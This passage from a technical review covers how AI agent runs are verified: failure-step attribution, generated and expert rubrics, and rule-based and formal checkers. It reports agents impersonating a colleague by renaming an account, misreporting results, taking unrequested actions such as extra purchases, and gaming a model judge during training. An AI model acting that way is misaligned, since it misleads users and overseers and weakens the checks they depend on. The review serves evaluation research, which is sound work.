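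The definitions can pick out different steps even when there are no labelling mistakes. In a run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code is. It renames its own chat account "Alex Turner", sends the question to someone else, and spends the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues place the origin at the decision to rename the account. But if the agent would still have sent the question to the wrong person without renaming the account, the decisive error is the message.

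Many failures have no such turning point. Rahman and colleagues found none in about 43% of failed runs, where the failure built up gradually. A judge asked to name a single failing step in such a run has to choose one arbitrarily.

The wording of the task can affect the results as much as the judge's ability. In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked eight models to find the first unrecoverable mistake in short, invented agent runs. The models named the exact step in only 9% to 15% of cases when the prompt listed the possible kinds of failure, but came within one step in 77% to 94%. Mazaheri and Mazaheri suspect that some models followed different conventions from the labels, which mark the decision that caused the error. Those models may have marked the later observation that revealed it, or counted steps from one instead of zero. However, a margin of one step is generous in a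 short run. In a run of five steps, always guessing the middle one would be within one step of three of the five possible answers. A Claude model wrote both the runs and the labels, and no people checked a sample, so the study is better evidence that the question was ambiguous than of the models' skill.

Ambiguity does not explain the poor results on long, real runs. In Rahman and colleagues' software-engineering runs, GPT-5.5 found the exact first mistake 21.9% of the time. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised this only to 48.7%, and the average error was 6.9 steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason, called downstream contamination. A plausible but wrong action can set off error messages and failed retries that look much worse than the action, so a judge that scores each step separately tends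 to place the failure too late.

Newer models have not closed the gap. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Who&When, where the short transcripts average 9 steps and the long ones 29. By contrast, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found the exact first error in 85 of 100 faulty mathematical solutions and recognized 97 of 100 correct solutions as correct. The table gives the best score on each test among the judges discussed here.

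| Source and date | Material | Judge | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, September 2026 | Software engineering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, September 2026 | Computer use | GPT-5.5 | 32.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, September 2026 | Science, shorter runs | GPT-5.5 | 63.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When, short | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% |
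| Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When, long | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When, all runs | DeFA using GLM-5.2 | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When Pro, planted errors | DeFA using GLM-5.2 | 80.3% |
| *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, November 2026 | Mathematical solutions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.0% |

These rows use different tasks and definitions, so they can't be used to rank the models. The scores on long Who&When transcripts are also imprecise, because they appear to be based on only 28 runs. Claude Opus 5 scored 35.7% on them, trailing the older Opus 4.8 by one run.

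Comparing the two DeFA rows is more informative. DeFA maps which steps used the results of earlier ones and traces suspicious events back to their source. With the same underlying model, it did far better on planted errors than on natural ones. The planted set also accepts several answers for some runs, which makes it easier. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution about the step judge's perfect record in locating faulty actions at Mohammadi's support desk, where all the faults were planted.

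Training on labelled runs can improve the results. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the failing step in 47.6% of short transcripts, while prompting the model directly found it in at most 14.3%. They conclude that the model's activations contain information about the failure that does not appear in its answers. But only the classifier was given labelled examples, so some of the gain may come from learning how the labellers choose a step.

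People also find it hard to agree on which step is wrong. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* with 18 pieces of written reasoning, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error but only 43% of the time on where it first occurred. Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement, because a writer can try out an idea without committing to it.

### Finding an error and choosing a repair

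An agent that notices its mistake still has to decide what to do next. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests these two abilities separately. In each of its 10,626 cases, a model receives the latest tool results and a partly completed plan containing one or more errors. The model must explain what went wrong and produce a new plan. Some errors come from the previous round, while others have spread over several rounds. A model judge scores most of the rubric, which covers the plan's structure, the diagnosis and the recovery strategy.

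In the September 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall scores, with 69.2 out of 100 on recent errors and 66.9 on errors that had spread. On recent errors, it scored 78.9 for diagnosis but only 55.2 for recovery. GPT-5.2 scored higher for diagnosis, at 81.8, but much lower for recovery, at 41.2. Yet 92.6% of the tasks succeeded when the tests continued from GPT-5.2's new plans. Many repairs worked but took unnecessary steps or changed sound parts of the plan.

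One component of the recovery score shows why success alone says little about a repair. If the shortest route to completion takes G rounds and the agent's plan takes T, the plan scores

S × min(1, G/T),

where S is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A repair that takes four rounds when two would do scores 0.5. Calculating this requires the known shortest route and the rest of the run, neither of which is available to a verifier that must approve the repair before the agent acts.

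Redundant tool calls were the hardest of the 14 error types to diagnose for both models that Guan and colleagues analysed by type. A call with a missing argument usually fails visibly, but a second lookup of the kettle order returns a valid record, and only a comparison with what the agent already knew shows that the call was redundant. Because the study used simulated tools, it cannot show how often real services would make such errors easier or harder to notice.

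### What a verdict can assert before the outcome

Calling a step *permitted* means that it breaks none of the stated rules, given the facts on record. A verifier can often establish this before the agent acts, as with the payment-method check, but not if a rule requires the agent to do something later.

A step is *justified* if the agent had adequate grounds for it at the time. This too can be judged before the action, and a bad result does not change the judgment. The empty search was still a sensible decision. A refund can also be justified but mistaken, if the agent relied on a delivery date that had been entered wrongly.

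*Usefulness* can only be predicted in advance. Let p(H) be the chance that the agent will complete the task after trajectory H. Before the result of action aₜ arrives, its expected usefulness is

E[p(Hₜ) | Hₜ₋₁, aₜ] − p(Hₜ₋₁),

where E averages over the results the action might produce. Once the result is known, the change is p(Hₜ) − p(Hₜ₋₁). The empty search can score well on the first measure and badly on the second: it was worth trying, but failing to find the order leaves the agent with more to do. Developers can estimate p by running the agent many times from the same point, provided they can restore the environment. The estimate then applies to that agent, and a more capable one might recover easily from the same position.

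Whether a step belongs to a successful run is unknown until the run ends. Every step in the run also gets the same verdict, so the verdict cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones, and it depends heavily on what happens after the step. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents that had made a first mistake still solved 72% of software-engineering tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks, and the researchers attribute the difference to feedback such as failing tests. Calling an error decisive is a stronger claim, because it is about what would have happened without the error. Replaying the run with a corrected step can test that claim, whereas a judge that only reads the transcript has to predict the result.

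A gate that must decide before an action can therefore check whether the action is permitted and justified, but it has to predict whether the action will be useful. AgentProcessBench does not measure how well a judge would make that prediction. Its instructions tell judges to ignore hindsight, but Fan and colleagues give them the complete trajectory, including everything that happened after the step being judged. One instruction requires judges to look ahead, since a false statement can receive 0 instead of −1 if nothing later relies on it. A judge at a gate would not see these later steps, so its accuracy could be well below 81.6%.

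## Where the criteria come from

To decide whether a refund is permitted or a reply is clear, a verifier needs stated conditions to check. Each condition is a criterion, and a list of criteria, often with points attached, is a rubric. Developers take criteria from a written policy, ask experts to write them, or have a model generate them for each task.

A policy such as the kettle shop's 30-day limit has authority because the shop adopted it. But the policy reflects what the shop wants, and the customer may want something else. If a customer asks for a replacement kettle and the agent issues a refund within the rules, the agent still passes every criterion drawn from the refund policy. Policies also leave details unspecified, such as when the 30 days start.

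Experts can write criteria for what a policy leaves out. In *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025), practitioners define each agent's role in a team and the criteria for its work, and a classifier trained on human labels predicts whether the agent did its job. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two annotators separately turned each request into yes-or-no conditions without seeing any replies, and a senior reviewer kept the conditions on which they agreed. This protects against one annotator's quirks but can also drop a condition that only one of them thought of, and the user never confirms the result.

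The work of writing criteria grows with the number of tasks. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a computer, has 1,191 audited criteria for about 180 tasks. A model can write a rubric much faster than a person can, but having a model write it doesn't ensure that it is right. Developers have to compare the model's criteria with an expert's, or the verdicts reached using the rubric with people's verdicts.

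### The Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier with generated rubrics, which a team led by Microsoft researchers built for agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. The Universal Verifier starts work after a run has ended, and a language model carries out most of its ten steps:

1. Write a rubric of separate criteria from the request alone.
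2. Score every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
3. Select the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
4. Extract the evidence in them.
5. Use that evidence to decide which conditional criteria apply.
6. Compare the rubric's assumptions with the screenshots, and produce a score based only on the agent's recorded actions.
7. Score the rubric again with the screenshots, which override anything the agent claims.
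8. Look for unrequested actions with material consequences, and deduct points for them.
9. Decide whether the agent achieved the user's goal.
10. Classify each failure and name the step where it occurred.

One typical run, with 47 screenshots and three criteria, took 65 model calls. Selecting screenshots separately for each criterion helps the verifier find a detail in the middle of a long run. Scoring with and without screenshots reveals claims that the evidence contradicts. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the figure on the page the agent had opened was 2.8%.

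The verifier reports two results. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the parts of the task. If A is the set of criteria that apply, mᵢ the points available for criterion i and eᵢ the points earned, then

process score = Σ eᵢ / Σ mᵢ, with both sums over the criteria in A.

The outcome verdict is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It differs from the process score mainly when something outside the agent's control gets in the way. The process score penalises avoidable failures, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing facts or giving up after one attempt, but not obstacles such as a login wall, a sold-out product or a closed business.

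Suppose a customer tells an agent to order a blue kettle, or the white one if the blue is sold out, and to report the delivery date shown on the product page. The blue kettle is sold out. The table shows how three possible runs score on an invented rubric.

| Criterion | Points available | Orders the white kettle, reports the wrong date | Meets a login wall at checkout and says so | Orders correctly, but adds a warranty |
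|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the kettles on the shop's site | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| If the blue kettle is in stock, order it | 4 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| If the blue kettle is sold out, order the white one | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Report the delivery date | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Added after the run: buy nothing else | 4 | Does not apply | Does not apply | 0 |
| **Process score** | | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/8 = 1.00 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
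| **Outcome** | | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The agent that met the login wall gets full marks for process, even though the customer did not get a kettle. If the total had still included the criterion about the blue kettle, this agent would have scored 8/12 because it didn't order an item that was not for sale.

A process score is coarser than a set of step checks, because one criterion can cover many clicks. The diagnosis in the last step of the procedure links a failure to an individual action.

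### Faults in generated rubrics

Rosset and colleagues found that an early version of their verifier often invented requirements. One user wanted a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers on Spotify. The rubric also included criteria for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without these three criteria, it scores 5 out of 6 and passes. The researchers now instruct the model to include only what the task requires.

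Another of their examples is less clear-cut. On a task about a hotel in Jakarta and the nearest coffee shop, the score rose from 2 out of 8 to 9 out of 9. Invented criteria explain four of the six points lost under the old version. The other two were for identifying the right hotel. The old version gave no credit for this and the new one gave full marks, so the verifier's judgement of the same behaviour had also changed.

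A rubric can also penalize one error several times. A user asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. The agent picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The Universal Verifier deducts points for the choice but not the lookup, though the outcome still counts as a failure. Under Fan and colleagues' labelling rule, the lookup would also count as wrong because it depends on an uncorrected mistake. The same run can therefore get quite different process scores under two reasonable conventions.

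The third fault is fitting the criteria to the behaviour under review. When a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, the rubric tended to contain criteria that the agent had already met. At the kettle shop, a judge that has just read about a refund in store credit might check only whether the agent issued a refund. Rosset and colleagues therefore have the model write the rubric before it sees the run.

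This leaves the model without information about conditions on the website. Conditional criteria help when the request itself includes a contingency. For example, one rubric requires the price of a window seat only if a direct flight exists.

In *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the verifier inspects the application, or the recording of the run, before it writes the rubric. It can then find out, for instance, where a notes program stores its files. Every mandatory criterion must still follow from the user's request, so the verifier can look for evidence in that folder but can't make the folder itself a requirement. On tasks with scientific software, VeriCUA accepted 5.4% of failed runs, while checker programs that a model wrote without this inspection accepted 21.7%. But VeriCUA gave no verdict on 30% of the runs, and the comparison counts these as rejections, so some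 of the difference comes from withholding verdicts.

### How much comes from the design?

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges of web agents, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on 140 runs that people had labelled. They report the false-positive rate, which here is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts, or one minus the catch rate. They also report Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance. If the judge and the labels agree on a share pₒ of runs and would agree on a share pₑ by chance, then

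κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the headline comparison, the Universal Verifier has a false-positive rate of about 1%, compared with 45% for WebVoyager and 22% for WebJudge, but the earlier judges ran on older models. The table also includes tests in which the team changed the models.

| Judge | Model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | κ |
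|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

Switching WebVoyager from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cuts its accepted failures from 45% to 10%, while replacing its design and keeping GPT-4o cuts them only to 36%. Most of the drop towards zero therefore comes from the newer model. The design contributes more to overall agreement, raising κ by about 0.2 with either model. It still helps with GPT-5.2 because the earlier judges became strict on that model and rejected many good runs. The change in design includes access to more information, since WebVoyager does not read the agent's actions.

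Rosset and colleagues credit good rubrics with roughly half of the gain in κ during development, but they call this evidence anecdotal. It comes from the order in which they made changes, not from a test that removed only the rubric improvements. In a related test, κ rose only from 0.53 to 0.54 when GPT-4o scored rubrics written by GPT-5.2 instead of its own, but it rose from 0.59 to 0.66 when o4-mini did the same.

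Chance and tuning may also have lowered the near-zero figure. The published rates imply only about 59 failed runs, and even a judge that accepted none of them could have a true acceptance rate of about 5%. The expert had also used these runs to develop the verifier. On a separate set of 106 runs, the verifier accepted 8% of failures and κ was 0.58, based on labels that annotators gave after seeing its verdicts. With the labels they gave beforehand, κ was 0.39. On both sets, the verifier rejected almost a third of the runs that people counted as successes.

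### Human judgement in the prompts

The Universal Verifier's instructions fill about 2,000 lines, which the first author wrote and revised over three weeks and 32 experiments. They include decisions about what users care about. Users are assumed to forgive an agent that rounds $5.95 to $6, or that books a table through a different site from the one they named, but not one that buys an unrequested warranty. The assumption about booking sites would be wrong for a user who has a voucher for the named site.

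The expert developed such rules by reading runs. The verifier had failed many agents over minor problems, such as an unsupported remark that most courses on the learning site Coursera are free to audit. The expert then wrote a general rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures.

To test whether software could do this work, Rosset and colleagues deleted the prompts and had Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, write new ones. The agent still had the surrounding code, the design principles and the human labels for scoring each attempt. Its κ levelled off at around 0.55 in about a day, compared with about 0.7 for the expert. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, although these rounded κ values give a ratio closer to 80%. The agent mostly tightened wording and adjusted thresholds in response to individual failures, and it missed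 the larger changes that had helped the expert most.

When it started from the expert's prompts, the agent exceeded the expert's best result. Its most effective change gave the process score to the outcome check and required the check to find a specific critical fault before failing a run that had scored 95% or more. This makes the two results less independent than the original design intended. Chance may explain part of the improvement, since κ varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with identical prompts. The agent rejected one set of changes for lowering κ, then accepted the same changes after measuring the starting point again.

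In this experiment, automation was better at refining a person's standard than at setting one, though Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model and a newer agent might do better alone. The verifier runs without supervision, but each verdict applies decisions that the expert made earlier. The labels for the 140 runs don't independently test those decisions, because the annotators followed the same principles. To that extent, the relocation claim is right about where the trust goes. Written prompts still have an advantage over a person's unstated standards, because others can read the rule about booking sites and dispute it.

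### Model-written against expert-written rubrics

Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when a model, rather than a person, writes the criteria. Seven models had to pick the better reply in each of 1,147 pairs, selected to be difficult, often because the worse reply was longer or looked more polished. They chose correctly 47% to 60% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves and 73% to 85% of the time with human-written ones, a gap of 22 to 28 percentage points for every model. Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, but reached 75% with just two human-written criteria.

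The generated rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. Between 54% and 76% of their criteria matched no human criterion, though some of these may have been sensible. In one case, a user asked for a program to convert every possible database query from one system to another. The human rubric required the reply to acknowledge that this was unrealistic. The generated rubric required particular programming tools and assumed full coverage was possible, so the judge rejected an honest partial solution and accepted a program falsely described as handling every query.

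Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested newer models on 105 health questions with expert rubrics. GPT-5.6 Terra answered each question, then edited its answer to meet every criterion in a generated rubric. The researchers measured the effect on the expert rubric as

Q = (expert criteria met after editing − expert criteria met before) / expert criteria not met before.

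If an answer meets six of ten expert criteria and the edited version meets seven, Q is 25%. Q was 11% with rubrics by Claude Opus 5, and not distinguishable from zero with rubrics by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. An agent that fully satisfied these rubrics would have improved very little by the experts' criteria.

The reverse test gave a different result. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to fail every generated criterion, the answers lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met. Edits for one criterion at a time showed the same pattern, which suggests that the losses did not come only from failing everything at once. Meeting a previously unmet generated criterion left the expert rubric results unchanged in 82% to 87% of cases, but breaking one that the answer had met left them unchanged in only 47% to 57%. Generated rubrics are therefore more useful for detecting when work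 gets worse than as a target for improvement, at least for these answers. The pattern did not hold for every answering model that Skalnes and colleagues tried.

*RubricRAG* (2026) offers a partial explanation. On health questions, models captured the general intent of human rubrics but missed the detailed clinical conditions. Showing the models rubrics for similar questions brought their criteria closer to the human ones. Generated rubrics also differ considerably between models, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

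These comparisons concern single replies. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of agent behaviour from records of real use, had a more favourable result. Two annotators rated its generated rubrics at 4.75 out of 5 on average, and their main complaint was that adjacent score levels were hard to tell apart. But approving a finished rubric is easier than noticing what it omits, and the generated rubrics in *RubricBench* did badly on omissions.

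Consistent scoring doesn't show that a criterion is right, because a clearly worded criterion can still require the wrong thing. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a judge scored criteria for software changes five times each. Its verdict varied on 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by the smaller Qwen3-32B. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for improving generated rubrics automatically, advises that human experts always review the results.

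### Criteria drift

Experts may not know all their criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners build checks for a model that extracted names from tweets. A tool suggested criteria and chose the checks that best matched the practitioners' grades of sample outputs.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first rejected any output with an entry that was not a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entries were. Another had to work out whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One person twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

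Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before they judge outputs. Their study had nine people work on one short task, which is enough to show that drift happens but not how common it is.

Developers can allow for drift in the criteria and still follow the rule that the rubric must come before the run if they revise the criteria on old runs and settle them before judging new ones. The expert behind the Universal Verifier did roughly this, using labelled runs to improve the instructions for writing later rubrics. After a revision, developers have to grade the old runs again, or a change in the standard will look like a change in the agent.

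### Harms that no rubric foresaw

A rubric that lists what an agent should do does not cover the many things it should leave alone. One user asked a web agent to compare shipping costs for a coolant sensor at two shops, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart. No criterion written from the request covered this, which is why the Universal Verifier searches separately for side effects after scoring the rubric. It looks for any lasting change, enrolment or addition that the user did not request. A side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure, while the deduction from the process score depends on how serious the effect is.

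The verifier recorded between 2 and 20 side effects per 1,000 runs, depending on the benchmark and the agent, and may have missed others. The general rule also needs interpretation, because an agent may have to create an account to complete a purchase the user requested.

Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that in November 2026 an investor, Matt Smith, gave an agent a photo of a shopping list and received 72 eggs that were not on it. The agent could not explain why it had added four cartons of 18. A rubric with one criterion for each item on the list could have given this order full marks. A gate that compared the cart with the list before payment would have exposed the eggs. By the agent's account, Smith checked out the cart himself, so human approval at that point did not stop the order.

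## Checks by program and by proof

A program can compare a shopping cart with a shopping list if both are lists of product codes. If the list is a photo, as Smith's was, a model or a person has to read it first, and a misread line can make the comparison wrong. Many exact checks on agents depend on this kind of reading.

A program can check a criterion on its own when the criterion refers only to recorded values. For a refund, it can check whether the order number is right, whether the eligibility check came before the payment, whether the amount is $40, and whether the refund is the only change in the final database. A person or a model judge still has to decide whether a reply is clear, or whether two differently worded emails mean the same thing.

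### One rule made precise

Under the kettle shop's policy, a supervisor must approve refunds above $100. A programmer might write this as a condition on every refund r:

amount(r) > 100 ⇒ there is an approval a with order(a) = order(r) and time(a) < time(r).

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true too". A gate can check the condition before each payment. Five invented runs show how closely the gate's decisions match what the shop wants.

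| Run | Condition | What the shop presumably wants |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds $160 without approval | Fails | Fail |
| Refunds $80 twice on one order without approval | Passes | Fail |
| Refunds $160 after a supervisor approved $110 | Passes | Fail |
| Refunds $160 after a supervisor approved it by phone | Fails | Pass |
| Refuses a customer who is entitled to $160 | Passes | Fail |

A better formula solves the second and third cases. Let T(r) be the total refunded on the order up to and including r, and let limit(a) be the total that the supervisor approved. The condition becomes

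T(r) > 100 ⇒ there is an approval a with order(a) = order(r), time(a) < time(r) and limit(a) ≥ T(r).

But the programmer has decided that the $100 limit applies to each order, when the shop may have meant each customer or each payment. The policy's wording doesn't settle this, so someone has to ask the shop which it meant.

No formula can decide the fourth case, because the record doesn't include the phone call. The fifth case passes because the condition applies only to refunds, so a run without one satisfies it automatically. Catching the refusal requires a second rule about what the shop owes its customers, and that rule depends on facts such as whether the kettle really arrived cracked.

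### Matching a reference solution

Four systems described in 2026 combine exact checks with model judgements. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's actions with a reference solution. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to translate each request into logic. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of an agent's plan. *interwhen* (2026) describes a Microsoft library that turns a written policy into code.

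| System | What the exact part decides | What a model decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 | Whether tools, identifiers, order and timing match | Whether free text is equivalent | Which actions solve the task |
| FormalJudge | Whether the facts satisfy the formulas | What the request requires and which facts hold | Which kinds of fact to look for |
| Lean4Agent | Whether each step's requirements follow from earlier steps | What each step requires and should achieve | Which types of condition are available |
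| Interwhen | Whether a proposed action meets the coded rule | How to express the policy as code | What the policy is, and whether the code is acceptable |

Gaia2 is a benchmark set in a simulated smartphone with apps for email, chat, shopping and so on. For each of its 800 basic scenarios, people wrote down the smallest set of write actions (actions that change something) that completes the task, and which of them must come before which. The agent can read and search as much as it likes. The verifier then works as follows:

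1. It checks that the agent used each write tool exactly as often as the reference solution does.
2. It goes through the reference actions in order and looks for a matching action by the agent.
3. It compares identifiers and other rigid values exactly.
4. It passes free text, such as the body of an email, to a model judge along with the task and the reference text.
5. It checks that the agent had already done everything the action depends on. If timing matters, the action must fall between 5 seconds early and 25 seconds late.

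The run passes only if every reference action finds a match. On 450 human-labelled runs, the verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time. The same model, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed only 72% of the time when given all the actions and criteria in one prompt. Going by the published figures, the single-prompt version accepted about a third of the failed runs, compared with under 1% for the full verifier. Since the model was the same, the improvement must come from splitting up the work and having code do the exact checks.

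This accuracy depends on having a single right answer. The verifier fails an agent that sends a message through a different app than the reference solution does, so the scenarios must leave agents little choice in how to do the task. It also fails an agent that enters a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it. Froger and colleagues consider this an advantage for safety, because a check of the final state would miss the mistake. In a working shop, however, there is no reference solution for a new customer request.

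The model judge remained a weak point. When Froger and colleagues used the verifier to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its answers with convoluted code that the judge accepted. This happened on search tasks, where the final message is the only write action, so the exact checks have almost nothing to compare. Adding a check on the message's style stopped the behavior.

### Translating a request into logic

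Zhou and colleagues designed FormalJudge as an alternative to model judges, arguing that one unreliable system cannot make another reliable. A model splits the request into conditions and the conditions into simple facts. Ordinary code reads the facts it can find in structured data, and a model answers yes-or-no questions about the rest. The system writes the facts and conditions in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. Z3, an automatic solver, then determines whether the conditions hold.

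In their introductory example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if they fly, the hotel must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. FormalJudge checks two conditions:

total cost ≤ budget, so 750 ≤ 800, which holds

flying ⇒ check-in ≥ arrival, so 15 March ≥ 16 March, which fails.

The verdict is right, but the second condition is looser than the user's request. "On the day they arrive" means check-in must be on the arrival date, but the condition also allows any later date. If the hotel were booked from 20 March, the traveller would have no room for four nights, and the solver would still correctly report that the condition holds.

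In Zhou and colleagues' worked example of an agent that invents results, an ordinary program given the same facts and formula would reach the same verdict as the formal proof. They argue that a formal proof can cover every possible input, whereas a Python script checks only particular executions. But the Dafny code in this example contains the facts of one run as fixed values, so there is only one input to cover.

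FormalJudge still did better than a plain model judge in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven agents on three benchmarks. Both judges used Claude Opus 4.5.

| Benchmark | Plain judge's accuracy | FormalJudge's accuracy | Where the reference labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe behaviour) | 53–72% | 72–84% | Majority vote of three models |
| VitaBench (deliveries, bookings, travel) | 59–74% | 64–82% | Models; for individual actions, Claude Opus 4.5 |
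| Deceivers (invented results) | 61–71% | 90–97% | Whether the researchers had broken the agent's tools |

The same model that acted as the judge on VitaBench also labelled the individual actions, though with extended reasoning. Those scores therefore measure how well two uses of Claude agree, and they don't show how often either judge was right. The shared model does not explain FormalJudge's lead, since the plain judge also ran on Claude.

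The Deceivers labels don't depend on a model's opinion, but they have another weakness. The researchers expected a run to be deceptive if its tools were broken and the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem. FormalJudge's first formula for deception is

tool error ∧ substantive answer ∧ no disclosure,

where ∧ means "and". This is nearly the definition behind the labels, while the plain judge had to decide what counts as deceptive for itself. The definition can't account for the whole gain, because a judge that wrote its own Python script from a similar checklist reached only 70–80%. Asking about one fact at a time, with only the relevant part of the record, may account for some of the rest.

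Zhou and colleagues trace most of FormalJudge's remaining errors to splitting up the request and extracting the facts, the two steps that a model carries out. The solver cannot correct errors made in either step.

### Proving a plan and coding a policy

Lean4Agent applies proof to an agent's workflow, the written plan of its steps and the information each one uses. A model labels every step with preconditions, which must hold before the step, and postconditions, which should hold after it. Lean then checks that each precondition follows from the postconditions of earlier steps. At the kettle shop, it could reject a plan that counts the days since delivery before any step has looked up the delivery date.

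The proof assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, the model carrying it out can achieve the postconditions, as Wang, Huang and colleagues openly state. An agent with a valid plan can therefore still open the toaster order instead of the kettle order. To find such failures, Lean4Agent checks the postconditions again after the run. It uses Lean or Python where it can and a model judge for conditions stated only in words.

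Agents did better work with plans that passed the proof. Averaged over five models, they solved 58% of 50 hard programming tasks with plans that passed and 43% with plans that failed. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 37% and 28%. Each group contained only three plans per benchmark, so unusually good or bad plans could have affected the result. Even with plans that passed, agents failed about four in ten of the programming tasks.

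*Interwhen* does most of the translation before the agent starts work, when it turns the policy into code. If the agent later tries to refund the wrong card, for example, it receives a message that this is not allowed and can correct the request. Lara and Sharma add that the agent gives no answer if verification fails, and *interwhen* includes a version that restarts the reasoning up to a set number of times.

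With Interwhen, one review of the code can cover many runs. FormalJudge interprets each new request, so anyone reviewing its conditions would have to do so for every task.

### Why studies of rule-based checks disagree

Two studies appear to disagree on whether programs judge an agent's work better than models do. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared both with human verdicts on 120 desktop tasks. Their programs matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and a model judge that read the agent's log and a selection of screenshots matched it on 95. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents and found that the benchmarks' own rules rejected many successful runs.

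Lù and colleagues report that 83.8% of the runs the rules accepted had succeeded (precision), but that the rules accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs (recall). The most precise of the 12 model judges, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

In all the studies, when a program accepted a run, its verdict was more reliable than a model's. The studies differ on how often programs reject good work, mainly because the programs compare different things. In one web task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence ending in "Acadia National Park" failed because the rule accepted only those three words. OpenComputer's programs instead read the state of the application, such as the contents of a spreadsheet's cells. This lets them detect that an agent typed two entries into one cell instead of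 two neighbouring cells, which is hard to see in a screenshot.

Wei and colleagues also kept only tasks whose results code could check, and left out 17 with at least one criterion that code could not fully check. In a drawing program, for example, code can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to determine whether it visibly connects the right two boxes.

The programs, which were written by coding agents, also needed repairs. At first their verdicts matched people's only 85% of the time on the comparison tasks. Wei and colleagues then ran an agent on 450 practice tasks and compared the programs' verdicts with those of a model evaluator. The verdicts differed on 159 tasks. The program was wrong in 76 of these, and the system repaired 68. Agreement with people rose to 94%. A model evaluator can therefore help developers find mistakes in the programs even if it is worse than them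 overall.

Rigid rules can also distort comparisons between agents. On WebArena, one of the benchmarks that Lù and colleagues examined, experts put the success rate of GPT-4o at 42% and that of Qwen2.5-VL at 33%. Under the benchmark's rules, the rates were 26% and 30%, which reverses the agents' order.

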